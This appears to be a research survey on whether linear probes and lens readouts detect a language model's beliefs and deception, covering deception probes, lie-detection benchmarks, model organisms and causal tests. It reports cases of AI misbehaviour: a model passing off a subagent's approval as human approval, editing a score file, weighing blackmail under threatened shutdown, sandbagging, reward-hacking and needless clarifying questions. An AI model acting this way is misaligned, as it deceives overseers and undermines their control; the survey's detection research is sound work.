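A probe may follow a persona because of how researchers train the probe. They usually present statements in a neutral context, where the model would try to answer questions about them correctly. The true statements are then also the ones the model would endorse, so the labels don't determine whether the probe learns truth or endorsement. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in the secret-bit game from the first section, where the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite.

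Let T be +1 if a claim is true and −1 if it is false. Let S be +1 if the model is going to say it and −1 if it isn't. Suppose a probe computes aT + bS before applying the sigmoid. In honest examples T and S are equal, so the total is (a + b)T. Training on these examples can make a + b large, but they don't favor any particular split between a and b. The table compares a probe that mostly tracks truth (a = 3, b = 1) with one that mostly tracks the intended output (a = 1, b = 3).

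| Claim | T | S | Total when a = 3, b = 1 | Total when a = 1, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and said: "Canberra" in an honest answer | +1 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| True and not said: "Canberra" when the model says "Sydney" | +1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| False and said: "Sydney" when the model says "Sydney" | −1 | +1 | −2 | 2 |
| False and not said: "Sydney" in an honest answer | −1 | −1 | −4 | −4 |

Honest training data contain only the first and last rows, where the probes agree exactly. The probes disagree in the middle rows, the rows that matter for detecting lies. If a model lies by answering "Sydney", the second probe gives a score of 0.88 to the claim that Sydney is the capital and 0.12 to the claim that Canberra is. An investigator who trusted this probe would conclude that the model believed Sydney was the capital.

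The algebra is the same as for negation, with the listener's role in place of polarity, a parallel Jayabahu also draws. The ally-trained probe's AUROC of 0.006 for truth is therefore also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The probe may be an excellent detector of something other than truth, so its low score need not mean that the model has stopped representing the truth.

In one case, two probes that passed the same check on honest examples gave conflicting results on deceptive ones. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B various instructions to deceive rivals, trained a separate probe on the ally trials under each instruction, and compared each with a fixed probe trained under one reference instruction. Under one of the instructions, both probes classified new ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the probe trained under that instruction scored an AUROC of 0.080 for truth, while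 the fixed probe scored 0.986.

Training on both allies and rivals fills in the missing rows of the table. In Jayabahu's main comparison, it also roughly doubled the number of examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe might merely have been copying it. Jayabahu therefore ran a version in which the model had to infer the bit from the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe was at chance until at least layer 16 and then rose to an AUROC of 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit perfectly by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading a result the model had computed.

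Steering had a larger effect along the direction that read the truth less accurately. In a model instructed to deceive rivals, Jayabahu steered along each direction at one layer and measured how often the model told rivals the truth when the bit was 1. This rate varied between 37% and 52% with the direction trained on both ally and rival trials, which read the truth better, and between 16% and 93% with the direction trained only on ally trials. This could be because the ally-only direction partly represents the intended answer, which is close to the output. The result also weakens the causal test that Marks and Tegmark used, because a direction that makes a model call false statements true may represent what the model is about to say. Jayabahu cautions that applying the same push on every trial might only bias the model towards one answer.

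The mixed training requires labeled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. Even with such examples, T records whether a statement is true, not the model's verdict on it. The two differ only when the model is mistaken, and researchers tend to leave out such cases because they choose simple statements that the model probably gets right. The false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted do make the two differ. But their truth probe gave similar readings when a falsehood was only in the prompt, so it did not distinguish the model's verdict from a claim in the prompt.

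## Thinking about deception and deceiving, as probes see them

A model can consider deceiving someone without intending to do it, just as it can consider a claim without believing it. Deception probes, which score intent to mislead, therefore face a problem similar to that of probes that look for the claims a model holds true. A model may represent deception because it has recognised someone else's trick, is weighing whether to deceive, is describing a liar, or is misleading the user. A lie detector should raise an alarm only in the last case.

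### Words for deception in audit transcripts

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to audits of Claude models, which observe a model in situations where it could misbehave. One audit let Claude Opus 4.5 search for whatever it was curious about, and it looked up recent research on model internals. The auditor returned fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. As the model read them, the lens readout filled with "fake", "injection", "false" and "fraud", which described the auditor's trick. The model then ignored the results and told the user about research progress that it had invented. An alarm triggered by the search results would therefore have flagged a conversation in which the model did deceive the user, but it would have been responding to the auditor's deception.

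The same words appeared when Claude Opus 4.6 was the deceiver. In one transcript, it had a subagent (a second model working for it) approve its own action, then presented the approval as if a human had given it. The readout contained "fake" and "fraud" as the model wrote the message. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and the readout contained "manipulation" as it typed the false values.

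In a third transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and considered inventing one. The word "panic" appeared in the readout as the model changed course. "Fake" stayed there as the model wavered, whether it was leaning towards inventing a bug or making one more honest attempt to find one.

The clearest separation between thinking about a misdeed and committing it comes from a blackmail scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. The readout contained "leverage" and the first part of "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, and "threatening" just before its reply, but the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The readout also contained "fake" and "fictional", which seem to reflect the model's suspicion that the scenario was a test. When Gurnee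 and colleagues removed the directions for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

Those 180 runs came from six prompts, with 30 runs each. Every run of a prompt starts from essentially the same activations, and each prompt that led to blackmail also led to many runs without it. A probe that read the activations just before the reply would give the same score to a prompt's runs with and without blackmail. It might measure the risk of blackmail, but it couldn't predict which runs would contain it.

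Training a model on text about deception can also have a lasting effect on its readout. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that researchers had first trained on documents about cheating at coding tests, then rewarded on coding tasks until it learned to cheat. When its reply to an ordinary coding request began with "I", the readout contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", while a comparison model showed essentially none. These words already appeared after training on the documents alone, before the model had learned to cheat. They could be a useful warning for an auditor, but they aren't evidence that the model is cheating on the current request.

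### How instruction pairs train a deception probe

Most deception probes learn from instruction pairs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe. A researcher gives the model one of two system prompts, telling it to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. She then inserts the same text, such as "The blue whale is the", as the model's reply to each prompt. The probe learns to predict, from the activation at each token of the reply, which system prompt the model received.

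The recipe leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe isn't trained on the part that makes the statement true or false, such as whether the whale is called the largest mammal or the smallest. This keeps it from simply learning to tell true statements from false ones. To score a real response, the researcher averages the probe's scores over the response's tokens.

In these training examples the model has not deceived anyone. It didn't write the statement, which is worded identically under the honest and dishonest instructions, and the label depends only on which instruction the model read. A direction that represents "the instructions call for deception" or "I am playing a dishonest character" would fit the labels as well as a direction for intent to mislead.

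This work starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained the probes only on short factual statements and tested them on quite different behaviour, including concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 on datasets of this kind, which is impressive transfer.

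*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, in one comparison, the best probe, a logistic regression, excelled at separating deceptive responses from transcripts unrelated to deception. Those transcripts give a model no reason to think about deception, so a probe that only detected whether the model was thinking about deception would also pass this test.

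The reported share of lies caught at a fixed threshold also needed correction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary responses. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the method scores whole responses. With a threshold based on whole responses, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing dataset.

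### False alarms and the choice of instruction

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of system prompts, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens used. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and each of the other factors explained less than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than the content of statements. The results show that the choice of facts matters little, but a probe that tracked the instruction, or the role it assigns, would depend just as strongly on the prompts.

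Some of the probe's errors support this second reading. The standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets of the model's own responses. It scored 0.984 on a dataset of straightforward lies that the prompt asked for. On a set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, it scored 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

In one MASK example, the system prompt assigned the model the role of Boeing spokesperson and instructed it to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. A customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, and the standard probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction,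 in which the model described invented events without trying to mislead anyone.

von Klinski and colleagues tested for confusions like this directly. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". A probe for honesty should prefer the first, and a probe for following instructions should prefer the second. Two other tests set truth against how probable a response was and against a character's private belief. Each of the eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one of the three tests. A simple linear probe passed all three after they trained it on facts that included correct answers in breach of an instruction, so better training data can remove some of these confusions.

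More specific prompts also helped. Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and overt lies. A probe trained on overt lies correctly classified the Boeing answer as honest. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, raised the average AUROC only to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset in hindsight raised it to 0.797.

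Picking the best probe in hindsight inflates the second figure, so they also chose a probe using half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe was also the best of the 16 on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% by chance. Developers can therefore do better than the standard probe if they know what kind of deception to expect. Otherwise, they would have to run several probes and accept false alarms from each.

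### Separate directions for knowledge and persona

The broadest test of these probes is Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. As Al Zami and colleagues describe it, the benchmark contains 72,863 lies and honest responses generated by four open models. Its seven datasets cover cases including insider trading, false answers given on instruction, and models fine-tuned to hide information about the user's gender. On most of them, instruction-pair probes had a balanced accuracy close to chance, which is 0.5. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest responses passed.

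The hardest dataset contains the denials of hazardous knowledge described in the first section. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset. Nearly all the lies (125 of 139) were claims not to know an answer, which look quite different from the lies of a character who manipulates or conceals.

Al Zami and colleagues tried to detect these lies with two directions, neither of which requires labelled lies:

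persona direction = mean activation for deceptive characters − mean activation for honest characters

knowledge direction = mean activation for known answers − mean activation for unknowable answers

For the first, the model played a range of deceptive and honest characters. For the second, the researchers used 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details of real places. After every question, they inserted the same reply, in which the model denied knowing the answer. This denial was false for the questions the model could answer and true for the rest.

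The persona direction mostly responded to wording. Checking whether a reply denied knowledge, without reading any activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916 on this dataset. When the researchers compared only identical denials, the three main versions of the persona direction did no better on Llama and Qwen than random directions often do. They barely reached the top of the random range on Gemma, and one version exceeded it on Mistral. The knowledge direction separated false denials from identical honest ones on two models and, narrowly, on a third.

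This result calls for some caution because the two groups of denials answer different questions. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, paired 120 trivia questions with the same denial of knowledge, after checking that Gemma 3 27B knew exactly half of the answers. Although the denial never changed, whether a separate, smaller model could answer a question predicted whether Gemma's denial was false, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The knowledge direction might likewise respond to how obscure a question is.

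Knowing an answer and playing a deceptive character are different states, and lying about what one knows seems to require something like both. Al Zami and colleagues therefore added the knowledge and persona scores. The sum ranked lies better than a trained probe did at the same depth on all four models, although on Qwen both were near chance. But the sum can be high when only one of the scores is. Scores of 2 for knowledge and 0 for persona give the same total as 1 and 1, so a model that knows an answer and honestly gives it could score as highly as one that lies. At thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors the researchers compared caught more than 47% of the lies.

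### Hidden beliefs in 13 model organisms

Poor results on a benchmark could also mean that some of its models were not lying. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of model organisms (models trained to have a known flaw) used in this research. They found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Most of the developers had checked the models' behaviour but not their beliefs.

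They then built 13 organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. The organisms had seven kinds of hidden behaviour between them. Some invented academic citations, some promoted themselves over rival models, and some deliberately failed mathematics questions in English. Others assumed the user was female, or male, and denied knowing the user's gender. To make each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions. They had a second model tidy the responses, then trained the original model on them without the system prompt.

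One of their two checks for the hidden belief was to keep only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed it. For example, a model organism might reason that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then tell the user it has no such information. But training had included written reasoning, so the organism might have learned to recite the belief without holding it.

The second check therefore used new tasks that made the belief relevant without asking about it. In one, a user asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on the assumed gender in 60% of such cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. Rates below 100% are expected, since a model can often answer these questions properly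 without using the belief. This behavior fits the working definition of belief better than a denial alone would.

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the model's reasoning and answer, but not the system prompt, and rated its confidence that the model had lied.
- An instruction-pair probe followed the Apollo recipe.
- A "did you lie?" probe read the activation as the model answered that question about its previous message.
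- A classifier used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions.

The third detector is the most interesting for separating thinking about deception from deceiving. All of its training examples contain the word "lie", so the topic alone cannot distinguish them. In some examples, the model had lied and then denied it, giving the same "no" as an honest model. Classifying these cases requires some other difference in the activation. That difference might still be the instruction to lie, which remained in the conversation.

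The four detectors were first tested on prompted lies, using trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between detector performance and a general capability index was between 0.41 and 0.71. Whatever signal the detectors pick up in prompted lies seems to become easier to find as models improve.

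On the trained organisms, every detector that didn't read the reasoning got much worse. The table gives median results.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

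The instruction-pair probe still scored a lie higher than an honest answer three times in four, so much of its drop in balanced accuracy came from the threshold. This matters in practice because a developer auditing a new model would have no labelled lies to use in correcting the threshold.

To test whether training had caused the decline, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompts about the user's gender. The instruction-pair probe was again at chance, so it failed on this kind of denial whether or not training had produced it. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline on the trained versions.

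The judge did best on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that this is partly an artefact of their method, because they selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief, let the judge read that reasoning, and didn't tell the models to hide their lies from someone reading it. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would do on a model that keeps its belief out of its written reasoning. On Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason in writing before it answers, the judge scored only 0.53 on prompted lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other auditing methods.

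### Where probes succeed

Probes detect lies very well when the lies resemble those in their training data. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on responses from the same dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The model's activations must therefore contain enough information to separate deceptive responses from honest ones, at least within one setting.

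Fine-tuned dishonesty can also be easy to detect. *When LLMs Learn to Be Consistently Wrong* trained several models on incorrect answers and found that linear probes could detect the trained behaviour across subjects, even in early layers. This result is more favourable than the one for the 13 organisms, but the probes may have detected a trained reflex rather than a lie.

The main problem is transfer to unfamiliar lies. After the contest, EleutherAI tested five linear probes on many kinds of deception. Each did remarkably well on some kinds but gave significantly reversed rankings on at least one. The group's best system with access to model internals reached an AUROC of 0.945 on the contest's validation data, while a version that only read and questioned the models reached 0.926. The system with access to internals used a single activation probe, which contributed only when a transcript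 involved tools and contained no checkable factual claims.

The deception team at FAR.AI, a research organisation, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that without reliable detection, developers cannot trust evaluations to reveal a model's real dispositions. This is one reason to continue work on probes. An imperfect probe could still help if it adds information to other evidence, as long as nobody treats its alarm as proof of a lie.

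### Misleading with true statements

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model replies, "Sydney is the country's largest city." The statement is true, but the user may well conclude that Sydney is the capital. The model has deceived without asserting anything false, so the five-line argument in the first section doesn't apply, and a perfect truth probe would not flag the reply.

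In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested whether models can deceive without lying and whether truth probes detect it. Each of 97 questions came with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading true statement. For a question about how manta rays move, the misleading statement was that they appear to fly with flapping wings. When told to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading statement 74 times, Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times, and Mistral 7B chose it only 22 times.

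Berger then trained some truth probes on isolated statements and others on statements that answered a question in a short dialogue. The table shows how often each probe classified a response as false.

| Model and training | Lies | Misleading true statements | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, isolated | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, isolated | 84% | 47% | 18% |
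| Gemma, dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, isolated | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes trained on isolated statements flagged lies much more often than misleading truths, of which they flagged around half. They were also tested on statements without the questions, and a statement about how manta rays appear to move is misleading only when someone offers it as an answer. When these probes flagged misleading truths, they are therefore better understood as mistaking true statements for false ones than as detecting deception.

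Training probes on dialogues increased the detection of misleading statements and reduced false alarms on honest answers. These probes may have learned to detect whether a reply correctly answers the question, which would be useful but could also make them flag a harmless change of subject. Berger suggests looking for a model's representation of what its listener will come to believe, which is closer to what deception involves.

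### What a label of "lie" presupposes

Every result above depends on responses labelled as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers cannot yet assign these labels with confidence, because doing so requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals.

It can be hard to tell planned deception from a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Smith and colleagues want to detect deception like the poker player's, but a reflex can produce the same behaviour in a model. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably responding to the name rather than trying to make Alice believe something.

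In a harder case, researchers trained a model to assess loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically in its summaries, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may only have picked up a habit of writing more harshly about some applicants. If it was a habit, a probe for deceptive intent should not flag the summaries, even though they mislead their reader.

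Smith and colleagues propose to distinguish deception from habit by changing what the target seems to believe and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. A dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may have learned only that whining works. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, that suggests a habit rather than an attempt to influence the owner's beliefs.

Labels on a model's internal components are not reliable either. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that software then labels. Features labelled as deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. Either the labels were poor or the deception was spread across many features, and the results don't establish which. The study did find some clear patterns in insider-trading scenarios.

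When a model is role-playing or a prompt has changed its beliefs, researchers who compare its pressured answer with its neutral one may also label a response a lie even though the model did not intend to deceive anyone.

Disagreement over labels suggests that these problems are common. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples by asking models for their beliefs and then putting the models under pressure. When another model reviewed the examples with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. The researchers fine-tuned models to judge whether they had lied, rather than using probes. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. If some of the labelled lies were changes of belief, the detectors may have learned to recognise the change of context.

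Labels can also be wrong simply because the answer key is wrong. One Liars' Bench dataset counts a model as lying if it answers hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly under harmless wording and incorrectly under harmful wording. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama 3.3 70B's responses, it disagreed with the key for 34% of the responses marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. The checking model may also have made mistakes, but if the key is wrong, a response marked as a lie may be a correct answer.

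To show that a model organism is lying, its makers must find some setting in which it reveals its belief, as Cooney and colleagues did with written reasoning. This check can therefore confirm only lies that at least one method can already expose. A detector's score on those lies may overstate how well it would work on a model that never reveals its belief.

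## Tests that separate consideration from commitment

Suppose a model says that Australia's capital is "Sydney", but a probe finds "Canberra" in its activations. Further tests can help show whether the model believes the answer is Canberra or only considered it. An answer the model only considered has to be strong in the activations just at some point while the model prepares its response, but a belief should also persist when the question is reworded and affect the model's other behavior. Any one of these tests can mislead, so they work best in combination.

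### Scoring every plausible answer

The simplest test is to score all the plausible cities instead of only the correct one. If Canberra is just one of several candidates the model is considering, Sydney and Melbourne may also score well, and the order may change between layers. If the model believes that Canberra is the capital, a truth probe should rate that statement as true and the same statement about any other city as false. The investigator should choose the cities, the layer and the threshold in advance, so that she can't use the correct answer to pick settings that produce the result she expects.

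The probe could score Canberra clearly highest only because it detects the association between "Canberra" and "capital". She should therefore also score negated statements, which a probe that detects such associations gets wrong.

### Changing the wording, the role and the incentive

A belief should persist when the question is rephrased, whereas a slight preference for one candidate answer may disappear. But a strong association can be as stable as a belief, and a reading may be unstable because the probe works for only one wording. Investigators should therefore record both the model's answers and the probe's readings for each wording.

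If the model answers "Sydney" because of a persona, its answer should change when she removes the persona. The probe's reading is less informative here, since a truth probe's output can change with the persona even when the model's answer barely depends on the representations the probe reads.

Changing the model's incentives is the most direct test for lying. A model that says "Sydney" to gain something should stop when it no longer gains from it, while an honest mistake should remain. But removing the incentive also changes the prompt, which could change the answer when two candidates are nearly tied. A better test keeps both cities in the prompt and switches which one the model benefits from naming. A model that lies for gain should switch its answer to match, but one that lies out of habit might not. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out every kind of lie.

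### Asking questions that depend on the answer

A belief should also guide the model's answers to related questions, such as where parliament meets. We have no reason to expect this of a candidate answer that was active only briefly.

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the expected result of such a test is clear for grammar. Changing a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular should change the next word from "are" to "is". For a belief, the expected result depends on the model's goals, and a careful liar would adjust its answers about parliament to fit the lie. The most useful questions are therefore ones where the claim affects the answer but the model has no reason to adjust that answer to fit a lie, like the translation task that revealed what some model organisms assumed about a user's gender.

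Showing that a model uses a claim doesn't by itself establish that the model believes it either. The investigator should also test whether the model still relies on the claim after someone disputes it. When Slocum and colleagues put false facts in a system prompt, models often stopped relying on them once they were disputed.

### Comparing the probe with the output

When a probe finds the correct answer, the output probabilities may favour it too, in which case there may be no hidden knowledge to explain. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares probe and output within a single run. It asks a model whether one event causes another, then asks the reverse, and checks a linear probe's reading of each question against the model's "yes" or "no".

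When a probe and a model's output disagree, the probe isn't automatically the better guide to what the model believes. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, studied models that had become worse at telling real things from invented ones after training on synthetic documents. They measured belief with truth probes and by the probability of the word "real", averaged over several phrasings and system prompts. Both measures showed the damage, but in different beliefs. Qwen3-14B's confidence that the fictional Tyrell Corporation was real rose from 3% to 53% when measured by output probability. The probes' scores for invented things rose only from 45% to 50% on average, while their scores for real things fell from 76% to 60%. An investigator with only one of these measures would have misjudged which of the model's beliefs had changed.

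### The logic of causal tests

A causal test checks whether the model's behaviour depends on the state that a probe reads. Before running one, the investigator should rule out simpler explanations of the probe's success, for example with a control task, the random-label check from the first section. She should also train a classifier on the text alone, because the prompt may reveal the answer.

In a removal test, a researcher deletes the information and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* describes an early version called amnesic probing, which showed that a probe's accuracy need not match how important the information is to the model. She has to remove every copy of the information without damaging anything else, because other damage could also change the behaviour.

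Swapping a state tests a more specific prediction than removing it. If a researcher replaces the state with its value from another case, the output should change to match that case, as it did when swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the number of legs in the model's answer. For both removals and swaps, the researcher needs to know the effect of equally large changes in random directions.

If a model is lying, making it believe its own answer should cause it to give a different one. Suppose a model believes that the capital of Australia is Canberra but says "Sydney" to mislead. If a researcher could make it believe that the capital was Sydney, "Sydney" would no longer mislead, and the model should name another city. If the model had only considered Canberra and rejected it, the same change should leave its answer as "Sydney". A switch would show that the answer depends on what the model takes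 to be true, but it wouldn't show an intent to deceive, because a model instructed to name any city except the capital would also switch.

A successful intervention therefore shows influence, which is only part of what belief requires. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, for example, Gemma 2 9B had to judge statements "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. Removing components that mattered to both a truth probe and the output changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for components that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Yet in one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy did not rise above its starting level of 40%. The shared components may have done little more than favour the word "True".

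Null results are also ambiguous, because the researcher may have removed the wrong direction. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, examined 25 cases in which Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, accepted a falsehood from the prompt while the correct answer was still active in a J-lens readout. Removing a truth probe's direction never restored the correct answer, but removing the lens direction for the false word restored it in 11 cases. Despite the probe's null result, the activations did contain a direction that controlled the answer in some cases.

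The two removals test different things, however. Removing information about truth would not obviously help a model answer correctly, even if the model normally used that information. Blocking a false word lets the next-strongest candidate replace it, which can restore a correct answer that the model never believed.

A probe may also miss most of the relevant information. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, where its AUROC was only 0.606. A probe trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869 using just 100 directions taken from the role-playing data. They ran no interventions, but removing the first probe's direction would presumably leave much of this information in place.

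A steering experiment can't detect an increase in deception if the model already deceives every time. Jayabahu steered such a model, which had learned through rewards to deceive its rival. Pushing its activations along the direction from which the truth could be read perfectly never made it honest in 1,000 trials at each strength, but the pushes were small, at most 8.6% of the activation's typical length.

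### Several tests applied together

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, combined many of these tests to study needless questions. A model saw three items in a workspace and a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and had to either act or ask for clarification. Each request had two versions with the same instructions but different workspaces, one that made the request clear and one that left it ambiguous.

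The study needed models that sometimes acted and sometimes asked when the request was clear, and only five of 13 model families met this requirement. Four of the five asked needless questions on 84% to 90% of clear requests. These rates don't show whether the models asked because they took the requests to be ambiguous.

The researchers trained one probe to detect whether the request was ambiguous and another to predict whether the model would ask. They used shuffled labels as a control. For Qwen2.5-3B, features of the prompt text alone predicted the model's behaviour with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, so they did not treat the second probe's near-perfect score as evidence of a mechanism.

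In four models, the ambiguity probe rated the request as clear (a negative score) even when the model asked about it. Qwen's average score was −2.22 when it asked and −2.65 when it acted. Phi-4 asked needless questions much less often, and its scores were −12 when it asked and −41 when it acted, so its needless questions did seem to reflect greater uncertainty.

Interventions gave different results for the two probes. Moving the activation along the decision direction, well past its usual value for acting, made the model act instead of asking a needless question in 72% to 100% of cases. Random directions almost never had this effect, but the researchers tested them only with a milder procedure that barely moved the activation. With that procedure, the decision direction changed 12% to 20% of cases in four models and 75% in Phi-4.

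Pushing the ambiguity direction towards "clear" stopped at most 1 of 74 needless questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma. Pushing it towards "ambiguous" caused a question in 0 of 13 cases in Qwen and 1 of 12 in Gemma. These samples are small, so the true rates could be as high as 23% and 35%.

Zavattari and colleagues conclude that four of the models know the request is clear and ask for clarification anyway. The evidence suggests that a model can read a request correctly and still act as if it hadn't, with no motive to deceive. But a state that has no effect on the relevant decision fails a basic test of belief. The probe may have found a record of the request's clarity that the model doesn't use, or the model may use such a record and the probe may have found the wrong direction for it.

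The Gemma results also show that changing a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a direction reveals little about what that direction represents. A direction derived from instructions to always ask or never ask changed all 76 needless questions, while the decision probe's direction changed only 9 under the same procedure. The stronger direction came from contrasting instructions about how to behave, and the requests were equally clear on both sides of the contrast.

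### Searching for the option a model rejected

A rejected option is a natural place to look for consideration without commitment. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave Gemma 4 31B text descriptions of small maps. Each map began with two actions, A and B, that led along separate branches to rewards, and the model had to name the better action. Sion then looked for the rejected route in the model's activations just before it replied.

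The probe had to identify the second state on the rejected branch from six possibilities. Each map had a partner with a different rejected branch but the same best action. A pair counted as a success only if the probe was right about both maps, so independent guessing would succeed on 1/36 of pairs (0.028). Sion fixed the method and the criteria in advance and used the test data once.

On 293 pairs, the probe's accuracy was 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's observed choice, but no activations, scored 0.195. The probe therefore failed its test, even though the model chose correctly on most maps.

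This did not show that Gemma ignored the rejected route. In follow-up work on other data, Sion found that the probe could not reliably identify even states named in the prompt. The probe represented each state by the context-free embedding of its label. Replacing these embeddings with activations from the point where the model read each label raised accuracy to 0.688.

The probe's success could have come entirely from information about the branch the model chose. Each map had only two states at the second step, one on each branch, and a method that identified the state on the chosen branch and then picked the other one scored 0.818. If the probe were compared only with guessing, its result would look like strong evidence that the model had considered the other branch.

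Sion redesigned the maps so that the rejected branch split into two paths, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The maps came in pairs, with the two paths swapped but the model's choice and the activations for the two candidate states exactly the same. A method that used only the choice and those activations would give the same answer for both maps in a pair, so it could be right at most half the time.

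The new probe passed its positive controls, which tested whether it could find information that should be there. It identified a state on the chosen branch, out of 12 possibilities, 88.6% of the time, and the continuation of the chosen route 75.6% of the time. It scored 52.1% on the rejected route, which was not clearly better than chance (p = 0.18). When the prompt revealed the difference earlier, so that the candidates' activations could also differ, the score was 70.3%.

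The controls make this null result more informative than the original one, but Sion treats it as exploratory. If the true advantage were two percentage points, a further test with 600 sets of maps would have had about a 35% chance of detecting it.

The same problem arises when we use a probe to look for "Canberra" after the model has answered "Sydney" to a question about Australia's capital. A simple classifier given this text could easily guess that the rejected answer was Canberra, so the probe needs to do better than that classifier before its reading is much evidence about the model.

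### Confidence and the decision to abstain

The best evidence that a model uses an internal state like a belief comes from research on confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used a four-phase experiment to test whether models decline to answer because they are unsure.

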